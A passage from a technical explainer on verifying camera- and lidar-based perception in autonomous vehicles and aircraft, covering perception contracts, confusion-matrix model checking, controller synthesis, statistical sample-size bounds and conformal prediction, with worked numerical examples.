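
The method starts with pairs of true and reported percepts, 24,144 for the car and 7,733 for the farm robot. It labels a pair harmless if the controller's response would preserve the invariant, and harmful if not. The learner finds a tree that separates the harmless pairs from the harmful ones without error. The solver then looks for another pair that the tree permits but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, it adds the pair to the harmful examples and the learner finds a new tree. When the solver finds none, the tree permits every harmless pair in the data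 and, up to the solver's accuracy, no harmful pair at all.

Rounding errors sometimes made the solver return false counterexamples. When it returned only false ones, Astorga and colleagues accepted the tree. They acknowledge that they have not strictly proved those contracts safe.

One of their trees covers a car that is between 0.6 and 1.2 metres left of the centre and points back towards it. Let D be the error in distance, in metres, and H the error in heading, in radians, both positive on the dangerous side. The main branch of the tree permits a percept if

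D + H < 0.163 and H < 0.132

The other branch allows D + H to reach 0.415 if the true position, the true heading and the reported heading together meet a further condition. There is no limit on errors in the harmless direction, which fits the one-step example, where a car that far out can't cross the lane in one step. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand but consider them interpretable. This one can be interpreted with some effort, although adding metres to radians makes it harder to explain to anyone who didn't work on it. The largest tree for the car had eleven branches, and each region needs its own tree.

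Astorga and colleagues also loosened the invariant so that V could grow as long as it stayed below 1.0. This raised the number of regions they call safe, where every training image was harmless, from 22 to 30. In the other ten, some of LaneNet's percepts would break even the looser invariant. The table compares their trees, restricted to the two errors, with the earlier method's balls under this looser invariant.

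| | Balls | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average computing time per region | 5 s | 94 s |
| Harmless training pairs permitted, safe regions | 94.7% | 100% |
| Harmless training pairs permitted, unsafe regions | 50.9% | 100% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, unsafe regions | 56.8% | 96.4% |

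The last two rows measure how accurately the contract classifies percepts, not how often LaneNet conforms to it. Astorga and colleagues count a pair as correct if the contract permits it and it is harmless, or forbids it and it is harmful. A score of 96.4% in the unsafe regions means the trees distinguish harmless percepts from harmful ones very well, but LaneNet could still be producing many harmful ones there. In the safe regions, the score is close to the conformance rate because almost all percepts are harmless.

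The trees can also cover a range of speeds, while the balls in the comparison required a fixed speed. When the contract had to hold at any speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, trees that used the true and reported values separately succeeded in all 40 regions, taking an average of 5 minutes for a safe region and 15 for an unsafe one. The extra minutes seem acceptable because an engineer computes a contract only once.

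The theorem behind these contracts also assumes that the mathematical model of the surroundings, including the car's mechanics, allows for everything the real surroundings can do. For example, a contract computed for a dry road doesn't guarantee safety if the car skids.

### Automated landing: adjusting the conditions

The methods so far fix the conditions and the requirement, derive the permitted set, and then measure conformance, which is how often the network stays inside that set. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead start by choosing the conformance they want and fit the contract to the network's real errors. If the resulting system is unsafe, they narrow the lighting conditions until it is safe.

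The main example is an aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position, yaw and pitch. The requirement is that the aircraft stays inside a series of boxes that shrink along a 3° approach path towards the touchdown area. If it leaves them, it has to abandon the landing.

A regression gives the centre of the permitted set at each state, and a second regression makes the radius large enough to include the chosen share of the errors. A reachability tool then computes every position the aircraft could reach if its percepts took any values in these sets. If all of these positions lie inside the boxes, the contract is correct. If only some do, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the percepts are furthest from the truth, and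 fits a new contract. If all of the positions lie outside the boxes at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

The contract has to hold wherever the aircraft might go, but where it might go depends on the percepts, which seems circular. Li and colleagues reply that a very rough overestimate of the reachable region is enough to start with, and that one can then use the contract to establish a much tighter estimate.

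For starting altitudes between 118 and 122 metres, the algorithm found a correct contract after 12 rounds, with a conformance of 92.4% on 40,000 samples. The aircraft stayed inside the boxes in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions. It left them in 8 of 10 landings under the removed conditions, so the algorithm had mostly removed dangerous conditions. One of these combined nearly normal brightness with a particular sun angle, at which glare on the runway hid the points that the network must detect. For starting altitudes between 100 and 140 metres, the algorithm found a counterexample instead, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

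Li and colleagues also tested a racing drone with 12 state variables, whose perception was much less reliable. They required only 70% conformance and measured 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under other conditions were unsafe.

They prove that the algorithm always ends with either a correct contract or a real counterexample. The proof assumes that the contract conforms, that it converges to the network's exact output as the conditions narrow to a single case, and that the system meets or violates the requirement by some margin. In an experiment, the permitted sets shrank as expected, which supports the convergence assumption, but the measured conformance was well below the level the proof assumes.

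Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the invariant with a stronger requirement, that the tracking error be a Lyapunov function for the system with the contract in it. The system then converges towards its target as well as staying within bounds. They describe these contracts as a strict generalisation of the earlier ones and use them to find the conditions under which a landing system is stable.

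### Designing the controller around a measured error

If the network's errors exceed the tolerance, an engineer can also change the controller. Dean and colleagues start from their bound on the perception error, which grows by at most S per unit of distance from the training states, and design a controller that tolerates errors within that bound.

Let R be the largest error at the training states, and let D be how far the system would stray from them if perception were perfect. The controller determines a fourth number, G, which is the largest deviation that a perception error of size 1 can cause. Two inequalities then hold as long as the system stays in the region that the engineers sampled:

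error ≤ R + S·deviation

deviation ≤ D + G·error

Substituting the second into the first gives

error ≤ (R + S·D) / (1 − S·G)

provided that S·G is less than 1. (The paper prints the result without the S in front of D, but its own inequalities give the version here.) Suppose that R is 5 centimetres, S is 0.2, D is 30 centimetres and G is 2. The error is then at most 11/0.6, or about 18 centimetres, and the deviation at most 67 centimetres. If the engineers sampled the error up to 1 metre from the training states, the argument is complete. With G = 5, S·G is 1 and there is no bound at all: errors cause deviations, which cause errors at least as large.

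Dean and colleagues therefore add a limit on G to the design of the controller. The limited controller reacts less to perception errors, but it also follows its path less closely. They show that the limit can't be relaxed in general, because for some systems any weaker limit allows an error function with slope S that makes the system unstable.

They tested the method on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from a driving simulator, with three kinds of perception, including a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Over 200 runs for each, the controllers with the limit stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed, causing control to fail too. The tests used a simple motion model in which each coordinate responds directly to its own control input. The proof requires known linear dynamics, so it does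 not cover the lane-keeping car's steering rule, which includes an arctangent and a limit. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) extends the idea to control barrier functions, which define the actions that keep a system in a safe set, and adds a margin for errors in the estimated state.

A controller can also use a contract directly, but only in reverse. The contract gives the permitted percepts for a known state, whereas the controller has only the percept and must allow for every state that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes learning this reverse map from data so that controllers can compensate for the uncertainty. Miao and colleagues learn one for a simulated cruise-control system and make the controller act on the riskiest state in the resulting set,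 such as the one with the shortest gap to the car ahead. The corrected system stayed safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original became unsafe, and those 33 took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues link the 12 failures to states missing from the learned sets.

### Nobody has proved conformance

Those 12 failures illustrate the main objection to this approach. A contract proves that a car is safe on the assumption that its network always stays inside the permitted sets, and nobody has proved that assumption for LaneNet, CropFollow or the landing system. In a cell where measured conformance is 90%, the assumption is false. Dean and colleagues avoid percentages, but they also depend on sampling, because their slope S comes from a finite set of images.

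Hsieh and colleagues accept the point. They call conformance a strong assumption and warn against reading the measured figure as the probability that the car is safe, because the figure depends on how the testers chose the states and conditions. Astorga and colleagues add that conformance cannot be proved, even in principle, without a formal account of which images belong to which true state, and no one has such an account. They argue that a contract is still useful because it gives testers something definite to check, one percept at a time.

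They also argue that the contract is a better test than watching whether the car stays in the invariant. In one of their examples, LaneNet sees two lanes on a three-lane road and misjudges the car's position. At low speed the car stays in the invariant, so watching the car alone would not reveal the mistake. The contract rejects the percept because the same mistake would break the invariant at a higher speed.

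This is a good defence of contracts as specifications, but sampled conformance still doesn't prove safety. In the 30 safe landings that Li and colleagues simulated, 410 of about 30,000 percepts fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The theorem therefore applied to few of those flights, if any. The aircraft landed safely because it could tolerate some percepts outside the contract, but the contract doesn't specify how many.

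The risk from stray percepts depends heavily on how they are distributed. Fourteen scattered over a landing are probably harmless, since the next image corrects each one. But the lighting hardly changes during an approach, so an error caused by glare in one image will probably recur in the next. The same 410 percepts could all have come from a single flight whose perception failed for almost half of its approach. One of the 30 flights left the region that the contract predicted, though it stayed inside the required boxes. An engineer would learn more from the longest run of consecutive violations in each flight than from the overall figure of 98.6%.

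## Stating the requirement as error rates

A perception contract forbids certain percepts outright, but real networks produce some of them anyway. Engineers can instead limit how often these errors occur and compute the remaining chance of harm.

The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a model gives each label to inputs of each true class. Developers routinely make such tables to judge a classifier. The chance of an accident also depends on what the controller does after a wrong label and how soon a correct one follows, so the engineers put the error rates into a model of the whole system.

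### From a confusion matrix to a chance of harm

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, outputs the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line's direction.

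The team divided positions into five classes, from far left to far right, and headings into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted its outputs. These are the counts for heading.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total converts the table's counts to probabilities. TaxiNet reports a straight heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%, and reports a right heading as left with probability 10.7%.

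These probabilities replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a percept z at random from the row for the true state x, the controller g picks a command, and the dynamics f move the aircraft. The chance of going from state x to state x′ is therefore

P(x → x′) = sum of P(z | x) over all percepts z for which f(x, g(z)) = x′

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the chance that the chain reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

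The published model can be followed by hand for two steering commands. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The controller turns right with probability 27%, nearly always because TaxiNet classifies the heading as left. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and a second right turn would take it past 35°. That second turn has probability 3.7%, almost always because TaxiNet classifies the position as centred (33.9%) and the heading as left (10.7%). The chance of turning too far within two commands is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. Two left turns in a row add almost nothing to this, because TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in the test images.

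Real aircraft don't swing from straight to the edge of the safe range in two commands, so the 1% applies only to this crude model. But the calculation shows which errors matter, because the second turn depends almost entirely on the 211 images in which TaxiNet reported a right heading as left.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules on the network's internal values that flags images the network will probably get wrong. When an image is flagged, the system takes another, and it stops after ten flagged images in a row. The guard accepts 82.1% of the images. Among these, heading accuracy is 76%, up from 70%, and position accuracy is 65.8%, up from 62.4%. These gains are modest, but the share of right headings reported as left falls from 10.7% to 4.8%, so the same two-command calculation now gives about 0.4%.

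The counts come from a sample, so the true rates may differ. To allow for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool, FACT, which computes a confidence interval for the chance of harm. PRISM analysed a horizon of 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, but FACT could not get beyond 4 steps in two hours. The team also had to leave out errors with a count of zero to make FACT fast enough. Those errors could still happen. After 2,101 left headings with no report of "right", the true rate of that error could still be about 1 in 700.

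The analysis also assumes that the test images are independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones, and therefore built a separate confusion matrix for each condition.

### Which errors do harm

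The same group also worked out, without using any images, which TaxiNet errors the system can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start with the controller and the aircraft's dynamics and assume the network can output anything. They mark the states in which the aircraft has left the safe range, then work backwards to find every output that would lead to them.

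Removing those reports leaves the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees safety. A network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption. The method first checks that the system is safe with perfect perception, since otherwise the controller is at fault.

The assumption yields separate rules for individual states. Suppose that the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres right of the line and points more than 11.66° to the right. With three classes each for position and heading, TaxiNet may then give any of three answers:

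- right of the line, pointing right
- right of the line, pointing straight
- near the line, pointing right

Only the first is correct, but all three make the controller turn left, which is what the aircraft needs.

The error rates in the paper's appendix imply that, in this state, TaxiNet gets both position and heading right with probability 31% and gives one of the three acceptable answers with probability 74%, if the two errors are treated as independent, as they are in the model. A requirement on plain accuracy would therefore count harmless answers, 43% of the total, as failures. The error rate to reduce is the remaining 26%, the probability of an unacceptable answer.

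Checking these rules requires the true state, which a tester has but an aircraft in service does not. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derive an assumption about the sequence of reports alone, which can serve as a run-time monitor. It has only 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and dynamics. With 303 possible network outputs, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and takes 82 seconds to compute. But because the monitor has no access to the true position, it has to reject any sequence that would be unsafe from some position the aircraft might be in. Over a long enough run, the chance that TaxiNet triggers it approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The rules for single states look more useful as a specification, and Boeing was using them to help draw up requirements for the network.

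### Working backwards from a target

A specification reverses the taxiing calculation: it starts from a tolerable chance of harm and works out which error rates are low enough. One method is parametric model checking, which treats the rates as unknowns and returns a formula for the chance of harm, a ratio of two polynomials. FACT does this in its first stage. Requiring the formula to stay below the tolerable level gives a condition on the rates. For large models the formula becomes unmanageable, and even a simple condition usually has many solutions, so somebody has to choose among them.

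Watson and colleagues solve a related problem, restricting where the system may start instead of how often the network may err. For a fixed network, they compute the chance of failure from each starting state and use it to find all the starting conditions that keep the overall chance of failure below a chosen limit.

A small example shows why the choice of rates matters. A car approaching a pedestrian has three chances to detect them, at falling distances, and any one detection is enough for it to stop. At most 1 approach in 10,000 may end with none of the chances taken. Assume that the errors are independent, which makes the sum easy but is optimistic if a detector that misses a pedestrian once tends to miss them again. If the miss rates are m₁, m₂ and m₃, the requirement is

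m₁ × m₂ × m₃ ≤ 0.0001

If the rates are all equal, each can be at most the cube root of 0.0001, or 4.64%, so the detector must find at least 95.4% of pedestrians at every distance.

A detector that finds 80% at the first distance, 95% at the second and 99% at the third has a mean detection rate of 91.3%. Its miss rates multiply to 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which meets the limit exactly. A detector with the same mean but a constant rate at all three distances would be unacceptable, because it would miss all three chances in about 6.5 approaches out of 10,000, or 6.5 times the limit.

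The engineers could safely require an average detection rate of 95.4% if the average gave the three distances equal weight, because for a given average the product of the miss rates is largest when they are equal. However, this would reject the 80–95–99 detector, which is acceptable, and test sets rarely give distances equal weight. If 90% of the test pedestrians are at the nearest distance and 5% at each of the others, a detector with rates of 99% at the nearest distance and 60% and 80% at the others averages 96.1% and passes. Yet it misses the pedestrian at all three distances in 8 out of 10,000 approaches.

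The limits also depend on the brakes. If the third chance comes too late for the car to stop, the 80–95–99 detector fails in 1 approach out of 100, a hundred times the limit, even though its confusion matrix is unchanged. The requirement must therefore split error rates by the variable that determines how serious an error is, which here is distance.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, build this into the measurement with distance-parametrised confusion matrices, which record error rates separately for each range of distances. They also define proposition-labelled matrices, whose classes are statements that matter to the planner, such as "there is a pedestrian ahead". If the detector finds four of five pedestrians, the car still stops, so a count of missed objects would include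 an error that doesn't affect the decision to stop. Both kinds of matrix feed into a model checker, which computes the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

### Choosing a controller for a given network

When a network's error rates are too high, engineers can also look for a controller that works despite them. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that automates this search. DeepDECS measures the network's errors, adds them to a system model that assumed perfect perception, and searches for controller settings that meet the requirements.

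One of their test systems is a robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either waits or goes on. This network takes five measurements, such as relative position and speed, instead of an image, but the method uses only the network's error counts. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision. Within that limit, the search looks for the best trade-offs between avoiding collisions and saving time.

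Calinescu and colleagues tested the network on 49,000 cases. They made separate confusion matrices for cases where its confidence was at least 0.8 and cases where it was lower.

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Collision courses detected | 2,302 of 2,482 (93%) | 2,786 of 3,139 (89%) |
| Clear courses reported as collisions | 1,266 of 26,361 (5%) | 8,447 of 17,018 (50%) |

The split gives the controller information that a single table wouldn't include. The network was wrong in 0.7% of cases when it confidently reported a clear course, and in 4% when it reported one without confidence. The robot can therefore go on after a confident report and be more cautious after an unconfident one. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding checks of this kind never makes the best available controllers worse. They also prove that if no controller could meet a requirement with perfect perception,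 none can meet it with the network, so engineers can rule out such a design before they collect any images.

The robot also gives a simple inverse problem. Suppose that it waits whenever the network reports a collision course and goes on otherwise. In the model, the other machine is nearby with probability 0.8, and it is then on a collision course with probability 0.25. After each wait, the robot looks again. If the network misses a share m of collision courses and raises a false alarm on a share a of clear ones, the chance of a collision at one waypoint is

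0.2m / (0.8 + 0.2m − 0.6a)

This is at most 0.1 when m ≤ (4 − 3a)/9. A network with no false alarms may therefore miss up to 44% of collision courses, compared with 28% for one that raises a false alarm on half of the clear courses. False alarms lower the limit because each one makes the robot wait and look again, which gives it another opportunity to miss a real collision course. Over the two tables combined, the tested network misses 9.5% of collision courses and raises false alarms on 22% of clear ones, which gives a collision chance of about 2.8%.

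A controller computed this way is specific to one set of error rates. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to compute a new controller during operation when an updated network has different error rates.

### Deliberately pessimistic models

Measured rates can make a system look safer than it is. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that the approach of Badithela and colleagues treats these rates as exact and ignores how the detection rate varies within each range of distances. They instead replace each rate with an interval, in three steps.

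1. Divide the distances to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, compute a confidence interval for the average detection rate. To be 95% confident about 20 bins together, they use a 99.75% interval for each one.
3. Fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance, and widen the interval at both ends by the amount that the curve changes within the bin.

The model checker then computes the lowest and highest chance of safety over all rates inside the intervals. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true chance lies between these two figures if the widening in step 3 is at least as large as the real variation within each bin. They leave studying that assumption to later work, though it largely held in their experiments.

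Each bin must be wide enough to contain the many images needed for a narrow confidence interval, but narrow enough that the detection rate changes little within it. In one synthetic test, the detection rate falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. A single bin for this range would have an interval from about 26% to 74%, however much data the engineers collected.

The more realistic test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that brakes when the detector YOLO11 reports a stationary car ahead. The team collected 181,000 detection results from 500 drives at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed 330 times. The aim was to see whether the models would predict this poor performance. The pessimistic model's range included the observed safety rate for every bin width. The version with confidence intervals but no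 widening included it only for narrow bins, and the version with neither, which followed Badithela and colleagues, never included it.

The drawback is a wide range of answers. Cleaveland and colleagues call their results quite conservative for large bins, and a range that runs from unsafe to safe doesn't help anyone approve a system. The intervals may be wider than necessary, because when they were widened by only 70% of the computed amount in the synthetic test, the range still included the true value. The guarantee also applies only to conditions like those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit by checking interval models against data from a new environment.

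### Writing error rates in English

Model checkers need requirements written in temporal logic, which few engineers write fluently. FRET, a NASA tool, translates restricted English into this logic. In December 2025, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues extended it to cover probabilities (*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*) and tried it on 334 requirements, including 21 perception requirements from industry. One of these, from the aerospace company RTX, has seven fields and requires an automated take-off system to notice an incursion (something on the runway that shouldn't be there).

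| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | in auto_takeoff mode |
| Condition | whenever incursion |
| Component | SensorSelection |
| Shall | shall |
| Probability | with probability > 0.99 |
| Timing | at the next timepoint |
| Response | satisfy incursionDetected |

The fields, read from top to bottom, form a sentence that engineers can discuss and that PRISM can check once FRET has translated it. The word "whenever" is also new. It applies the requirement at every moment during an incursion, whereas FRET's older "upon" applies it only when the incursion begins.

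The position of the probability in the requirement affects its meaning. Mavridou and colleagues considered putting it at the start, so that it would apply to the whole sentence: with probability above 0.99, every incursion leads to a detection. But if only 1 take-off in 1,000 has an incursion, a system that never detects anything meets this requirement, because 99.9% of take-offs have nothing to detect. They therefore put the probability after the condition, so that it applies to the chance of detection when there is an incursion.

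In the logic behind FRET, such a limit applies in every state of the model that meets the condition, rather than on average. If the model includes distance, a requirement of 0.99 applies at the farthest distance as well as the nearest. That would be needlessly strict for the car with three chances, so its engineers would write one sentence for each distance. The first could be "Whenever pedestrian_far the Detector shall with probability >= 0.80 at the next timepoint satisfy pedestrian_reported", and the other two would require 0.95 and 0.99. The engineers would still have to define "pedestrian_far" in metres.

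## Testing a trained model against the summary, before and during operation

Testers have to check a trained network against its requirement, whether that requirement is a set of permitted percepts or an error rate. Before the system goes into service, they know the true state behind every image, so the main problem is collecting enough images. During operation nobody knows the true state, so engineers have to use the contract differently.

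### How many images a claim needs

Hsieh and colleagues divided the lane-keeping car's positions and headings into as many as 160 cells and tested LaneNet on at least 300 images in each. Suppose that 285 of the 300 percepts in one cell fall inside the permitted set. The measured conformance is 95%, but another 300 images would give a slightly different figure, and the true conformance (the share over all the images that the testers could have drawn) may be lower. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much lower. If p̂ is the measured share among N independent samples and p is the true share, then with probability at least 1 − δ

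p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

With 300 images and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.062, so the testers can be 90% confident that true conformance in this cell is at least 88.8%. To claim at least 90% conformance with the same confidence, they would need to measure at least 96.2%.

This confidence applies to each cell separately. If each of 160 bounds has up to a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong bounds is up to 16. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. Testers who want 90% confidence that all the bounds hold can therefore divide the 10% by 160 and give each cell a δ of 0.000625. This increases the margin from 0.062 to 0.111, or they can keep it at 0.062 by testing 961 images per cell.

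A conformance of 90% is also far too low for a car. The simulated car's controller acts ten times a second, so on average one percept a second would fall outside the contract. At 99.9% it would be one every 100 seconds, which may still be too often. Demonstrating even 99.9% with Hoeffding's inequality requires shrinking the margin to 0.001, and because N is under a square root, a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many images. At 95% confidence, the testers need about 1.5 million images per cell, all of which must conform.

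Far fewer images are needed if none of them fails. If true conformance were below 99.9%, the chance that N independent images all conform would be below 0.999ᴺ, which falls to 5% at N = 2,995. So 2,995 images without a failure establish, with the same 95% confidence, that conformance is at least 99.9%.

| Way of showing 99.9% conformance | Images per cell | Images for 160 cells |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, 95% confidence in each cell | 2,995 | 479,200 |
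| No failures, 95% confidence in all cells together | 8,067 | about 1.3 million |
| Hoeffding margin of 0.001, 95% confidence in each cell | about 1.5 million | about 240 million |

The drawback of the zero-failure test is that good networks often fail it. A network with a true conformance of exactly 99.9% passes only 5% of the time, and one with 99.99% passes about 74% of the time. Retesting with a new set of images after each failure invalidates the argument, because a network at 99.9% has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

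Testers can allow for a few failures by using exact binomial bounds, known as Clopper–Pearson intervals. With one failure, the 99.9% target needs about 4,740 images. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use these intervals for the error rates of an aircraft-taxiing network. They chose them over the Wilson interval, a popular approximation that can be too narrow when samples are small and the rate is close to 0 or 1, which is the range safety testers mostly work in.

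For LaneNet, 300 images per cell are enough. Its measured conformance was over 90% in only a few cells of the finest grid, and a network with 99.9% conformance would almost never produce 20 or 30 failures in 300 images. Larger samples are needed only for a network good enough that it might pass.

### What the measured figure refers to

All these bounds apply only to the distribution the testers sampled from. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions, headings, roads and lighting uniformly, but real driving has a different mix of these conditions. Suppose the network conforms in some cell on every daytime image and on 80% of dawn images. A test with equal numbers of both will measure about 90%, and adding more images in the same proportions won't bring that figure closer to the 80% that applies to a commuter who always drives at dawn.

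The samples must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from one drive, all with the same glare on the road, are closer to one sample than to 300. Hsieh and colleagues could avoid this problem because their simulator can place the car anywhere and render a single image, which is much harder with a real vehicle.

Hsieh and colleagues warn that conformance, even if known exactly, is not the probability that the car is safe. The safety proof covers only runs in which every percept conforms. If conformance were 99.9% and violations were independent, about 9% of 90-step runs would include at least one violation. If violations clustered, fewer runs would. Per-image conformance could be the same in both cases, so testers have to sample whole runs to draw conclusions about them.

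### Conformal prediction

To test a contract, engineers fix the permitted set and measure how often the network stays inside it. With conformal prediction, they instead choose how often the error should stay within a bound and calculate the bound from past errors. They then have to check separately that the system can tolerate errors of that size.

The method begins with N measured errors, called calibration data. It assumes that these errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in a ranking from smallest to largest. To cover it with probability 1 − α, the engineer sorts the calibration errors and takes the one at position

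k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 errors and a target of 95%, k is 19, so the bound is the largest error in the data. With 18 errors, k is still 19, but there is no nineteenth error, so the method gives no finite bound. The argument does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution, which makes the method attractive for vision.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. With only 19 errors, about 38% of those sets give a bound that is too small, covering less than 95% of new errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version, which chooses the position so that the coverage holds with a stated confidence over the calibration data. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, this takes at least 59 errors. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure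 test, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

### Covering a whole run

Errors within one run are not exchangeable. For example, a car that enters fog halfway through will have larger errors in the second half. The simplest remedy is to apply conformal prediction separately at each time step, using the errors from many runs at that step, and combine the steps with the union bound. For a run of 90 steps and an overall target of 95%, each step may fail with probability 0.05/90, or 1 in 1,800. That requires at least 1,799 calibration runs, and with exactly 1,799 the bound at each step is the largest error at that step in any run. Such bounds are usually too wide to be useful.

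It is better to treat each run as a single data point, which an engineer can score by its largest error. The runs are exchangeable even though the images within them are not, so 19 runs would be enough for a finite bound. But that bound applies everywhere, including the many places where the network is accurate, and its size depends on the worst moment of each run. In 2024, Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann published a method that addresses this by weighting the time steps, which allows a larger error at steps where errors tend to be large.

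Time is often a poor predictor of where perception fails, so Geng and colleagues give each region of the state space its own error bound. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced these bounds. In December 2025, they extended the bounds to regions in several dimensions and allowed the confidence level to differ between regions.

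Their method gives each run one score per region, the largest error that occurred while the system was there. Conformal prediction turns the scores for region i into a bound that the error exceeds in at most a share αᵢ of runs. If the shares add up to 5%, then by the union bound, every error stays within its region's bound in at least 95% of runs. Dividing the 5% among seven regions instead of 90 time steps makes the union bound much less conservative. With equal shares, 139 runs are enough for a finite bound, and if 1,500 runs pass through a region, its bound is the tenth-largest score.

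A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries. It starts from 1,000 random divisions of the state space, keeps the better half, recombines and alters them, and repeats this for 100 generations. A division is better if it gives small bounds in regions that the system visits often, especially early in a run, because early uncertainty grows as the run continues. Geng and colleagues choose the regions with one set of runs and compute the bounds with another. Using the same runs for both would break exchangeability, because the algorithm would have fitted the regions to the errors that are supposed to represent new ones.

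The last step is a reachability analysis, like the one for the landing aircraft, that lets each error take any value within its bound. If no reachable state is unsafe, at least 95% of runs are safe. This guarantee covers the whole run, unlike the measured conformance of a contract.

### Results for a mountain car and a racing car

Geng and colleagues first tested the method on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A network estimates the car's position from blurred greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. In the table, total width is the width of the reachable set summed over all steps, and the track is 1.8 units long. Coverage is the share of test runs in which every error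 stayed within its bound.

| Bounds | Total width | Width at the worst step | Computing time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Time-based, best version | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Seven regions reduced the total width by about a fifth compared with the best time-based bound, but the analysis took five times as long. When a reachable set crosses the border between two regions, different error bounds apply to its parts, and the software must track each part separately. With only two regions, the method did much worse than the time-based one, so the benefit depends on dividing the state space finely enough. Giving the regions unequal shares of the 5% made little difference.

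Geng and colleagues describe the blur as a realistic distribution shift because the network had not trained on blurred images, but the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs. The experiment shows that the method can give valid bounds for a network that works badly, as long as it works equally badly in calibration and in use. It doesn't show that the bounds would hold if blur appeared only after calibration.

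Their other test used a simulated racing car at one-tenth scale, which takes a corner between walls with 21 lidar readings as input instead of camera images. A network and a filter estimate the car's heading and distance from a reference path, and the controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the combined error. The advantage over time-based bounds was small in this test. With nine regions, the reachable sets covered 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based version. The analysis verified that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99. Coverage was 97.5%, higher than the 95% they asked for, so the bounds were wider than necessary. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the union bound, which adds up the regions' failure probabilities as if no run failed in two regions.

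Most of the computing time for the racing car came from its all-or-nothing steering, because the analysis must follow both choices whenever the sign of the error is uncertain. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones into a larger set that contains them. Reducing the limit from 300 branches to 100 cut the time from 213 hours to 109 and left the verified distance unchanged. A limit of 25 cut the time to 49 hours but reduced the verified distance to 9 centimetres.

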